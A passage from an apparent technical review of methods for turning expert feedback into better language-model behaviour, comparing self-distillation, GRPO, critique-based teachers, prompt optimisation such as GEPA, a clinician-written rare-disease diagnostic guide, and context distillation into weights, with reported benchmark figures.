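Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. The feedback on each program was the error messages and failed tests from running it, plus another of the policy's attempts that had passed, if there was one. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts.

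Both the content of the feedback and its assignment to particular tokens helped. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO but did worse than with a separate value for each token. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the initial self-teacher reached 42.7% and used about twice as many generations per step as SDPO.

SDPO can also work without written feedback, by showing the self-teacher a successful attempt from the same group. On undergraduate science questions and a test of using software tools, this averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 66.6% for GRPO. Nearly all the lead came from chemistry. On the other four tasks, the published results average 67.4% for SDPO and 67.1% for GRPO.

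The method depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead on the coding problems was large for bigger models and slight for small ones. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did worse than GRPO on the model with 1.5 billion weights but better on the one with 7 billion. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates to SDPO helped the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

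Feedback can be useful even when the self-teacher can't solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine problems it almost never solved. The starting self-teacher had solved almost none of them either. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. But an expert couldn't comment on hundreds of attempts at one task, so this use of the method needs automatic feedback.

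### Practised problems and new ones

The coding experiment measured accuracy on problems the policy had already practised. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with four random seeds each. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

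| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO seems to have taught the models solutions to particular problems. Models trained with it also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem than those trained with GRPO. On the Qwen models, SDPO was ahead after 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, even on practised problems.

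A fourfold saving on practised problems helps little if what the model learns doesn't carry over to new ones. That is a more serious flaw than learning fast and then stalling, which a developer short of expert time might accept. The training set had only about 65 problems, which may have encouraged memorisation. A project that relies on a few experts would probably have a small set of prompts too.

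The science results hold up better because the original experiment tested on new questions. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO and GRPO reached similar average accuracy on new questions from the training subject (66.1% and 67.0% over the five tasks). However, training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. For example, after SDPO training on biology, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%.

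Hübotter and colleagues had found little forgetting in their model trained on code. Its average score on several general benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. The amount of forgetting may therefore depend on the training task.

Adhinarta and colleagues explain the poor transfer by comparing a real self-teacher with an ideal one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

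The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ controls how far the teacher may differ from the policy. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers are correct and $e^{1/\beta}$ is 4. The ideal teacher then gives correct answers a total probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.8) = 50\%$, without changing how likely each correct answer is relative to the others. The researchers prove that, for a single prompt, training towards this teacher moves the weights in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient.

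A real self-teacher can also shift probabilities for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as the style of the solution in its prompt. To measure this effect, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each method's update and the update that would raise the reward on new coding problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was +0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's value was slightly positive but lower than GRPO's. SDPO's updates were nearly identical from one random seed to the next, so averaging over more rollouts would not have corrected their direction.

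All of these tests used tasks that a program could grade. They show that self-distillation can fail to generalise, but we don't know how well it would work on research plans or legal memos.

### Rollouts saved and judgements saved

SDPO's reported saving is a saving in rollouts. Programs and answer keys supplied the feedback, so any saving in expert judgements is an inference.

If an expert commented on every rollout, using a quarter as many rollouts would also require a quarter as many judgements. But SDPO still needed roughly 5,000 rollouts to match GRPO's final accuracy on the coding problems, and at an hour each, an expert would need about 5,000 hours to read them.

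Self-distillation may also let an expert cover more prompts in the same time, because SDPO can learn from a single answer and the expert's comment on it, while GRPO needs several graded answers to each prompt. Covering more prompts might in turn reduce the overfitting that Adhinarta and colleagues found.

It is an open question whether human comments would work as well as error messages. An error message often identifies the line that failed and the input that caused the failure. An expert may write only that a plan is "too ambitious", and the model has to infer which tokens made it so. Hübotter and colleagues warn that their method may not learn from uninformative or misleading feedback, and they leave open-ended writing to future work.

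### What a critique should contain

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested whether the form of the feedback matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. One self-teacher had the problem's reference solution in its prompt. Another had a step-by-step critique of the student's answer, written by the larger model QwQ-32B, which was given the reference solution.

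| Training signal | Attempts correct | Problems where the most common answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-teacher with reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-teacher with step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

On the share of correct attempts, the critique led GRPO by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27.

A reference solution often uses a different method or notation from the student's answer. In the examples that Kara and Ersoy examined, reading the reference solution made the model assign a lower probability to nearly every token in the student's answer, even when the answer was correct. Training on those probabilities penalises the student for wording. Reading a critique lowered the probabilities sharply around the mistake and raised them on the correct steps before it.

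To get this pattern, the critic had to copy the student's correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step with a correct one in the same style, and continue from there. Language models tend to repeat text from their prompts, so the copied steps made the student's correct tokens more probable. When the critic also copied the wrong step before correcting it, the same tendency made the mistake more probable. When the critic called a step correct without copying it, the step's tokens became less probable.

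Hübotter and colleagues had seen a similar effect. Adding the student's own attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered final accuracy on the coding problems from 48.3% to 44.5%. Before training, adding the attempt also increased how often the self-teacher's new program produced the same output as the failed one, from 10% to 30% of cases.

An expert could mark the first wrong step and explain the problem, and a model could assemble the full critique, so she wouldn't need to copy anything herself. That would keep her part short, though nobody has tested it with human comments.

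The comparison with GRPO probably overstates what feedback contributed. Kara and Ersoy let the self-teacher use Qwen3's optional thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, but turned it off for the student. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this difference alone can improve a student. On other mathematics problems, turning on the teacher's thinking mode raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 7.6 points. Replacing the correct reference solution with one for a different problem changed accuracy by only about two points, so most of the benefit came from copying the teacher's reasoning style.

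The gap between the self-teacher that read the critique and the one that read the reference solution is better evidence, because both had thinking mode on. But the gap is 5.27 points, which is fewer than two of the 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best score on those problems at any point in training.

The critique method also required more judgements. A reference solution can be reused for every attempt at a problem, so the reference-solution method needed 282 solutions in all. Each critique applies to only one attempt, so the critic had written about 1,600 by step 50, when the critique method did best.

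### Errors that re-scoring misses

A self-teacher can have the correct solution in its prompt and still fail to penalize a mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, looked for this failure in three models' wrong answers to logic puzzles and competition mathematics. One model flagged the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and the researchers kept a flag only if two models accepted it. They measured how much the self-teacher's probabilities shifted just after the first mistake, compared with correct sentences earlier in the same answer.

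The shift after a mistake was at most about 0.2 standard deviations larger than elsewhere when the prompt contained a reference solution, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 when it contained a critique by GPT-5.2. The reference solution also did not reliably separate right from wrong answers to the same problem, even when the researchers averaged the signal over the whole answer. In a test with mistakes labelled by people, it again failed to single out the wrong step.

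Their explanation is that finding a mistake requires comparing the answer with the solution, which takes reasoning, while re-scoring only produces probabilities for the next token. A model that writes a critique can make the comparison first, and re-scoring can then use the result. Small models are still poor at finding mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B located a mistake in about 20% of its own wrong answers, compared with 57–67% for GPT-5.2. One of Qwen3-1.7B's critiques listed five errors and described each as correct.

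Each critique quoted a short part of the wrong sentence and explained why it was wrong. The quotation mainly helped the self-teacher react in the right place, while the explanation mainly determined whether the mistaken reasoning became less probable. On the logic puzzles, removing the explanation reduced the downward shift from 0.62 standard deviations to 0.16. With a larger self-teacher, removing it turned a downward shift of 0.79 into an upward shift of 0.21, so quoting a wrong sentence without explaining the objection may make the error more probable.

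Maniparambil and colleagues quoted at most ten words of the mistake and measured the shift after the wrong sentence had ended, so their quoting need not contradict Kara and Ersoy's advice. On the mistakes labelled by people, the critique was corrective only when the researchers left out the quoted tokens. In training, they used only the part of the signal that lowered probabilities, which also avoids rewarding a mistake because the critique quoted it.

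Those runs trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO reached 50.9%. Adding critiques by GPT-5-mini raised this by 5.5 points, and a method that used reference solutions instead raised it by 5.8. The two together reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when Olmo wrote its own critiques.

The critic commented on only 16 to 18 of the 128 answers in each step, or about 1,700 of 12,800 answers over 100 steps. An expert in the critic's place would comment on about one answer in eight, although a program would still have to find the wrong answers first. Her comments might also be most valuable here, because she would look for the mistake, which re-scoring does not do. However, every critic in the study had a correct solution in its prompt, and the training experiments were small.

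### Unstable training and lost reasoning

In SDPO, the self-teacher changes with the policy, so a mistake learned by one can affect the other. When Hübotter and colleagues used the policy's latest weights for the self-teacher, accuracy on the coding problems never rose above 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher that kept the starting weights and 50.6% with one that blended the starting and current weights.

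Feedback can also contain facts that the policy can't know. Suppose an expert comments that a treatment is unsafe because the patient takes warfarin, which the prompt didn't mention. The comment makes the self-teacher more likely to write "warfarin", and training then pushes the policy to mention the drug without any evidence. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes a severe collapse to targets of this kind, which a model can't reach without the extra information. In multi-step agents, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 steps, and the reward later fell to zero. The paper proposes training the model with the extra information still in its prompt. Success rates then rose both with and without that information.

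A stronger self-teacher doesn't guarantee a better student either. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that search agents were often more successful with feedback in the prompt, but that training did not reliably preserve the improvement. The agents fell back on reasoning and search templates that had little to do with the question.

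Loss of reasoning ability can be harder to notice, because it may look like efficiency. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, GRPO's model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option, while SDPO's model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues count the shorter answers as an advantage, which they may be on such questions.

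On harder problems, though, a model may need to stop and try another approach. A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt is unlikely to write "Wait", so training can remove the habit from a student that still needs it. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that self-distillation can damage this kind of search in models that reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the work on mathematics and identifies progressive narrowing of the model's reasoning paths as the field's main failure.

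*Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds the damage concentrated where the model is unsure how to continue, and proposes protecting those places by selectively anchoring the policy to a reference. Giving the model a critique instead of a reference solution may also help. In Maniparambil and colleagues' logic puzzles, a critique made words such as "Wait" or "But" the most likely choice for 23.9% of the tokens they examined after a mistake, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. With a reference solution, both figures were 4.9%.

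### Checking the self-teacher against results

Other methods limit the damage that a mistaken self-teacher can do. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes one called RLSD, which takes the direction of each update from the reward and only its size from the self-teacher. Every token in a correct answer then becomes more probable, some more than others. A developer could use an expert's verdict to set the direction and her comment to set the sizes. But when every answer in a group fails, the reward again gives no direction.

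When the policy produces a group of failed answers, *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has it try again with feedback in its prompt. The method updates the weights only if a program confirms that some of the new answers are correct. In tests that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, it averaged 46.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 38.8% for SDPO. One summary comment covers the whole group, which could save an expert some writing, but she would still have to read enough of the answers to identify the common fault. Without a program to check the new attempts, she would have to read those as well.

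The same difficulty arises on tasks without a correct answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on chat prompts, using a large Qwen model as the judge to supply scores and critiques. The model being trained used the critiques to rewrite failed answers, and a good rewrite could replace a failed answer in the training group. This method matched the final performance of training on scores alone in about 2.2 times fewer steps. However, the judge also had to score the rewrites, up to one for each original answer. A full set of rewrites for every prompt would double the judgements per step, so the total number of judgements would fall by only about 9%.

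## Keeping expert guidance in the prompt

Self-distillation puts an expert's feedback in a model's prompt, then trains the model to respond as if the feedback were there when it isn't. A developer can instead skip the training and keep the feedback in the prompt for every query.

Suppose a hospital lowers its recommended dose of a drug. If the old dose is in the prompt, a pharmacist can edit one line and the next query will use the new dose. If training put the old dose into the weights, the developer needs new examples, another training run and tests of what else has changed. An expert can also check written guidance by reading it, delete a rule that turns out to be wrong, and use the same text with another model, including one whose weights the developer can't access.

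Written guidance may also need few examples. A capable model can follow thousands of rules it was never trained on, so a handful of failures may be enough to identify which rule is missing from the prompt.

### Rewriting a prompt after failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the search for such rules. The developer starts with a simple prompt and divides a set of examples into one part for feedback and another for validation. The method then repeats four steps:

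1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates, and the model uses it to attempt three feedback examples.
2. An evaluator gives each attempt a score and a written explanation, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. A model reads the prompt, the attempts and the explanations, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The original model tries the same three examples with the new prompt. If the average score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and the developer scores it on the whole validation set.

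When the budget of rollouts runs out, the developer keeps the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA keeps a varied pool by developing prompts that score best on at least one validation example. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three examples, B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. A is best on two examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time, B one-third, and C never. A search that always developed the prompt with the highest average would pick only A, and would lose whatever B does well on the third example. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the prompt with the highest average.

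One of the tasks was to answer questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's prompt included guidance that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. An expert who had seen a few failed searches might write much the same advice.

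### GEPA's scores and rollouts

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each. The scores are for Qwen3-8B, out of 100.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
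| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's largest leads were on the two search tasks, where a general rule about what to look for next can improve many answers. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, but its six-point lead is only about two of the 30 problems.

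The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000 (500 steps of 48). Over its complete searches, GEPA used about six times fewer on average. This somewhat understates GEPA's advantage, because its totals include validation rollouts, while GRPO's cover only training.

GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. It learned from between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best prompt. If an expert took an hour to grade each rollout, grading 737 would take about four months of full-time work, and grading all 3,936 in a complete search would take two years. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using smaller validation sets. They also note that GEPA could use human graders' written explanations, though their own tests used automatic evaluators.

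The two methods also received different feedback, with GEPA given the evaluator's explanations and GRPO given only scores. The results therefore show that GEPA uses written feedback well, but not that optimizing prompts works better than training weights when both use the same information. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA, and longer or better-tuned training might have narrowed the gap.

Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

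### Fifty cases and a panel of clinicians

*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) uses human experts in a method called Policy Iteration with Human Feedback (PIHF), which produces a written guide to diagnosis. The researchers call the guide a policy, but a model reads it as a document, and no weights change.

The clinicians described how they work through a case, and this description became the first version of the guide. They also wrote a rubric for finding where a model's reasoning went wrong, and decided which proposed changes to accept.

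In each round, GPT-5.4 used the current guide and biomedical search tools to diagnose 50 cases from LIRICAL, a public collection of rare-disease cases with known diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the attempts, linked failures to particular rules and proposed revisions. A clinician accepted a revision only if it was medically sound, was not a trick that happened to suit the test cases, and did not worsen results on the 50 cases. The process took 42 rounds, 17 of which changed the guide or the tools.

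That comes to 2,100 rollouts, but the clinicians judged proposed changes instead of grading every rollout. If each round took three hours of a clinician's time, the total would be 126 hours. Grading every rollout at an hour each would take 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The finished guide is twelve pages long and takes the model through eight phases, from a first impression to a ranked list of five diseases. One rule is to treat a gene's absence from ClinGen as neutral, because this database of expert-reviewed links between genes and diseases covers only 1,680 of about 20,000 genes. Another is to compare the leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that fit the patient's specific features better, because models tend to favour well-documented diseases. Neither rule contains the answer to a particular case, so both can help with diseases that the clinicians never discussed.

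### New diseases, other models and real patients

The 50 cases covered 43 diseases, but the experts' advice carried over to hundreds more. On cases of 679 other diseases, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first 59.0% of the time with the guide and tools, and 25.9% without them.

The same guide also helped other models without changes, though a model still has to be able to carry out the procedure it describes. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token, reached 57.2% on a second public collection, the PhenoPacket Store, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. But on LIRICAL it reached only 40.3%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.4, and it sometimes got stuck in loops without finishing.

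The researchers also tested the guide on harder cases, from real patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors could not explain their illness. Clinicians adapted the guide using 50 of the network's cases, and the researchers tested it on 465 others. The correct disease came first in 19.1% of cases with the guide and 15.5% without it. In a blinded review weighted to represent all 515 patients, physicians found the exact diagnosis in 31.8% of the outputs with the guide and 26.6% without it. The improvement looks real, but it is far smaller than on the public cases.

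Some of the gain on the public cases came from the search tools. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4 progressively more help. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the correct disease first, under a strict test that required a matching disease identifier. The middle column covers diseases missing from a major rare-disease catalogue.

| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL | PhenoPacket Store, uncatalogued | PhenoPacket Store, 573 further cases |
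|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical features only | 34.3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Plus a diagnostic prompt by GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Plus access to public biomedical sources | 44.9 | 30.7 | 48.7 |
| Full guide and purpose-built tools | 55.9 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

On the 573 further cases, access to sources accounted for most of the improvement, and the guide and purpose-built tools added less than eight points. On uncatalogued diseases, the guide and tools doubled the score. Because the last step added both at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the clinicians' written advice.

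### The same cases without the clinicians

In a follow-up, *From Answers to Policies*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (August 2026) ran two automatic methods, GEPA and ACE, on the same 50 cases. ACE collects lessons in a growing playbook. Both methods used GPT-5.4 and up to 2,100 rollouts. The figures are again the percentage of cases in which the correct disease came first.

| Guidance | 50 development cases | 320 unseen LIRICAL cases | All 1,193 unseen cases |
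|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| GEPA | 62.0 | 46.2 | 42.3 |
| ACE | 68.0 | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Clinicians' guide and tools | 66.0 | 54.4 | 57.5 |

ACE did best on the development cases, but the clinicians' guide did best on new ones. GEPA's final prompt helps explain why. It included a rule naming the disease to rank first when a patient had five particular clinical features, and that rule just restated the answer to one development case. A clinician reviewing the prompt could have rejected the rule at once, but GEPA's scores gave no reason to reject it.

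The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the clinicians' judgement, because their guide came with purpose-built tools. GEPA's result may also be unusually poor. It reached 37.3% on the 573 further cases, while GPT-5.5's prompt with access to public sources had reached 48.7% in the earlier study without tuning on cases.

Overfitting also affects prompt optimisation on ordinary benchmarks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used an optimiser to revise prompts for five tasks, including law and mathematics. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions but only 5.2 on new ones. They also tracked answers that went from right to wrong after a revision. Showing the optimiser these changes made its revisions less disruptive but did not improve accuracy on new questions. A developer with few expert judgements therefore still has to set some aside for a final test.

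### Turning the clinicians' method into instructions

The follow-up also automated the clinicians' part of the process with PIHF-MCP, in which a model investigates failures using instructions the researchers derived from the clinicians' feedback. When a search fails to find an article, for example, the model considers whether the article was missing from the results, left out of a summary, or ignored in the next query. It then chooses a test to distinguish these explanations instead of immediately rewriting the prompt.

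With GPT-4.1 Mini answering the questions, this method reached 59.9% on HoVer using 95 labelled examples and 259 rollouts, while GEPA reached 51.7% using 450 examples and a budget of 7,051 rollouts. On LiveBench-Math, this method reached 63.8% with 48 examples and 96 rollouts, and GEPA reached 64.1% with 242 examples and 1,839 rollouts. The HoVer comparison somewhat favours this method because it could also change the structure of the search program, while GEPA changed only the prompts.

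The investigator's instructions seemed to matter more than the model that followed them. On a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, three different investigators raised the score from 25.4% to between 40% and 42%. When the researchers gave the strongest investigator a short generic instruction instead, it tried two changes, found no improvement and stopped with most of its budget unused.

The detailed instructions also urged the investigator to be persistent and to aim for a quick gain of about ten points, which the generic instruction did not. That encouragement alone might have kept the investigator going, so it isn't clear that clinicians' habits of investigation carry over to logic puzzles. A fairer test would add the same encouragement to the generic instruction.

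### The running cost of a guide

A model has to process its guide for every query, so a 5,000-token guide adds 5 billion input tokens across a million queries. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $5,000, the same as 50 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. For a billion queries, the guide would cost $5 million. But for a specialised task with modest traffic, it could easily be cheaper than collecting enough judgements to train a model.

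Developers can reduce this cost by caching, which stores the model's processing of the shared text for reuse. Caching matters most for systems that take many steps. In one published case, the rare-disease system made 29 tool calls before reaching a diagnosis. Processing a 5,000-token guide before each call and again before the final answer would add 150,000 input tokens for that one patient.

Shorter guides help too. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an optimiser that adds worked examples to its instructions. However, shortening a guide may require dropping the unusual cases where expert advice is most useful.

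### When more guidance stops helping

Each new rule also leaves less of the model's attention for the others. *SIEVE* found that a model wrote better answers when it saw only the rules relevant to a question than when it saw all of them.

In a more extreme example, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Because the search was for the worst possible prompt, the result is weak evidence about typical prompts, but it shows that true and harmless sentences can interfere with an instruction the model would otherwise follow.

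A prompt also can't supply abilities that the model lacks. *TextResNet* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation in systems with several components, notes that better prompts cannot recover missing evidence or make up for the model's limits. In its tests on HotpotQA, the early revisions changed much of the prompt, while the last ones mostly adjusted formatting and special cases.

Some expert judgement is never written down. The rare-disease guide has firm rules for choosing between different families of disease, but when two candidates from the same family have similar scores, its instruction is to use clinical judgement about which one fits the whole patient. An experienced geneticist knows how to do that, but a weaker model may not. Adding more detail to the instruction may not help, just as Ye and Benton's rubrics did little to help a judge of research plans.

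### The same information in the prompt or the weights

A fair comparison of training and prompting would give both the same feedback. Some of the 2026 experiments described earlier come close, and they suggest that which method works better depends on how much feedback there is. On hard coding problems, where a program could comment on up to 2,750 attempts, Hübotter and colleagues got better results by updating the weights than by keeping the feedback in a conversation. In Ye and Benton's experiments, fine-tuning a judge on several thousand critiques also beat putting guidance in its prompt, although the budgets did not match exactly. With only a few hundred critiques, the prompt is probably the safer choice. In *SIEVE*, the two methods performed more similarly, but training took far more compute.

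The two approaches can also work together. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), one model wrote changes into another model's weights. When it wrote these changes for test prompts that would all contain the same worked examples, the changed model did better with those examples than the unchanged model did. In three of five settings, it also beat the unchanged model with 16 examples. The prompts contained worked examples rather than an expert's criticisms, and the weight changes were larger and less reliably confined to the intended task.

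## Moving guidance from the prompt into the model's weights

Once a guide works well in the prompt, a developer can train the model to behave as if the guide were still there. Self-distillation does this with feedback on a single answer. A guide applies to many questions, so context distillation takes more steps:

1. The developer starts with a written guide.
2. A model invents varied questions to which the guide applies.
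3. The teacher, which has the guide in its prompt, answers each question.
4. The developer trains the student, usually a copy of the same model, to match the teacher's answers from the questions alone.
5. The student answers new questions without the guide, and the developer compares its score with the untrained model's scores with and without the guide.

One rule in the rare-disease guide is that a gene's absence from ClinGen is neutral. An invented question might describe a patient with a mutation in a gene that ClinGen doesn't cover. The teacher has the rule in its prompt, so it keeps the matching disease on its list. The student gets the same question without the rule and learns to keep the disease too. After enough such questions, it should do the same for genes that never came up in training. Nguyen and colleagues kept their guide in the prompt, so nobody knows how well this would work.

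In symbols, the developer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid c,x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c,x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

where $c$ is the guide, $x$ a question, $y$ the teacher's answer, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The sum is zero when the student gives every next token the same probability without the guide as the teacher does with it.

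The number of training questions strongly affects how much a model learns from a passage. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on passages from a reading test. Training on 20 invented questions per passage recovered 51% of the score the model got with the passage in its prompt, and 100 questions recovered 65%. Training on the test question itself recovered 99%, so the weights can hold the answer, but a developer doesn't know in advance what users will ask.

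The teacher's answers also have to be good. In the shopping task that Asawa and colleagues built from 30 discount rules, the student got 30% of prices right when the teacher saw every rule and 36% when the teacher saw only the rules that applied. In a smaller run, the student got 27% right when the teacher saw every rule, even with the advantage of questions from the same program that wrote the test. It got 34% right with invented questions and a teacher that saw only the rules that applied.

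Even the better student got nearly two-thirds of the prices wrong. The method also depends on a model that can use the guide before training. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

### The teacher's answers or the student's own

A student that trains on the teacher's answers practises on text it didn't write, which causes the same trouble as imitating an expert's demonstrations. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead had the student write each answer without the guide. The teacher, with the guide in its prompt, then recalculated the probability of each token. They minimise

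$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid c,x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The answer now comes from the student, and the two models have swapped places in the divergence.

The swap matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a guide allows treatments A and B and rules out C, and the teacher recommends A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. One possible student recommends all three equally often. A second recommends A 96% of the time and B and C 2% each. With the teacher first, the divergence is 0.32 for the first student and 1.24 for the second, so training favours the first, even though it recommends C a third of the time. With the student first, the divergences are 0.68 and 0.58, so training favours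 the second student, which is safer but rarely recommends B.

Ye and colleagues tested both methods on two prompts, one for medical multiple-choice questions and one for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. An automatic optimiser had produced the prompts, so no experts took part. Both methods mainly moved behaviour into the weights, in the form of general instructions about how to approach a question. The table gives the percentage of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly.

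| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

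A lead of one or two points on 500 questions could be chance, but training on the student's own answers did better in five of the six rows. The small Llama model scored 30.7% on a yes-or-no task, which is worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Much of its gain may come from learning the format.

Every trained student also beat the model that still had the prompt. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result in their other experiments to extra practice, because the student trains on questions the prompted model is never given. If the same is true here, some of the gain came from practice rather than the prompt. A control run with an irrelevant prompt would help separate the two.

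The teacher in these runs kept its starting weights. When its weights changed along with the student's, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 50.0% on the medical task for a smaller Qwen model, and from 53.9% to 18.8% on a box-pushing puzzle. Hübotter and colleagues had the same problem with a self-teacher that used the policy's latest weights.

### A network that writes the weight change

Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for each text. Charakorn and colleagues train a second network once, and it then produces the weight change for any text in a single pass. The second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the target model's internal representation of the text as input. Its output is a small adapter, which the developer adds to the target model. Training minimises

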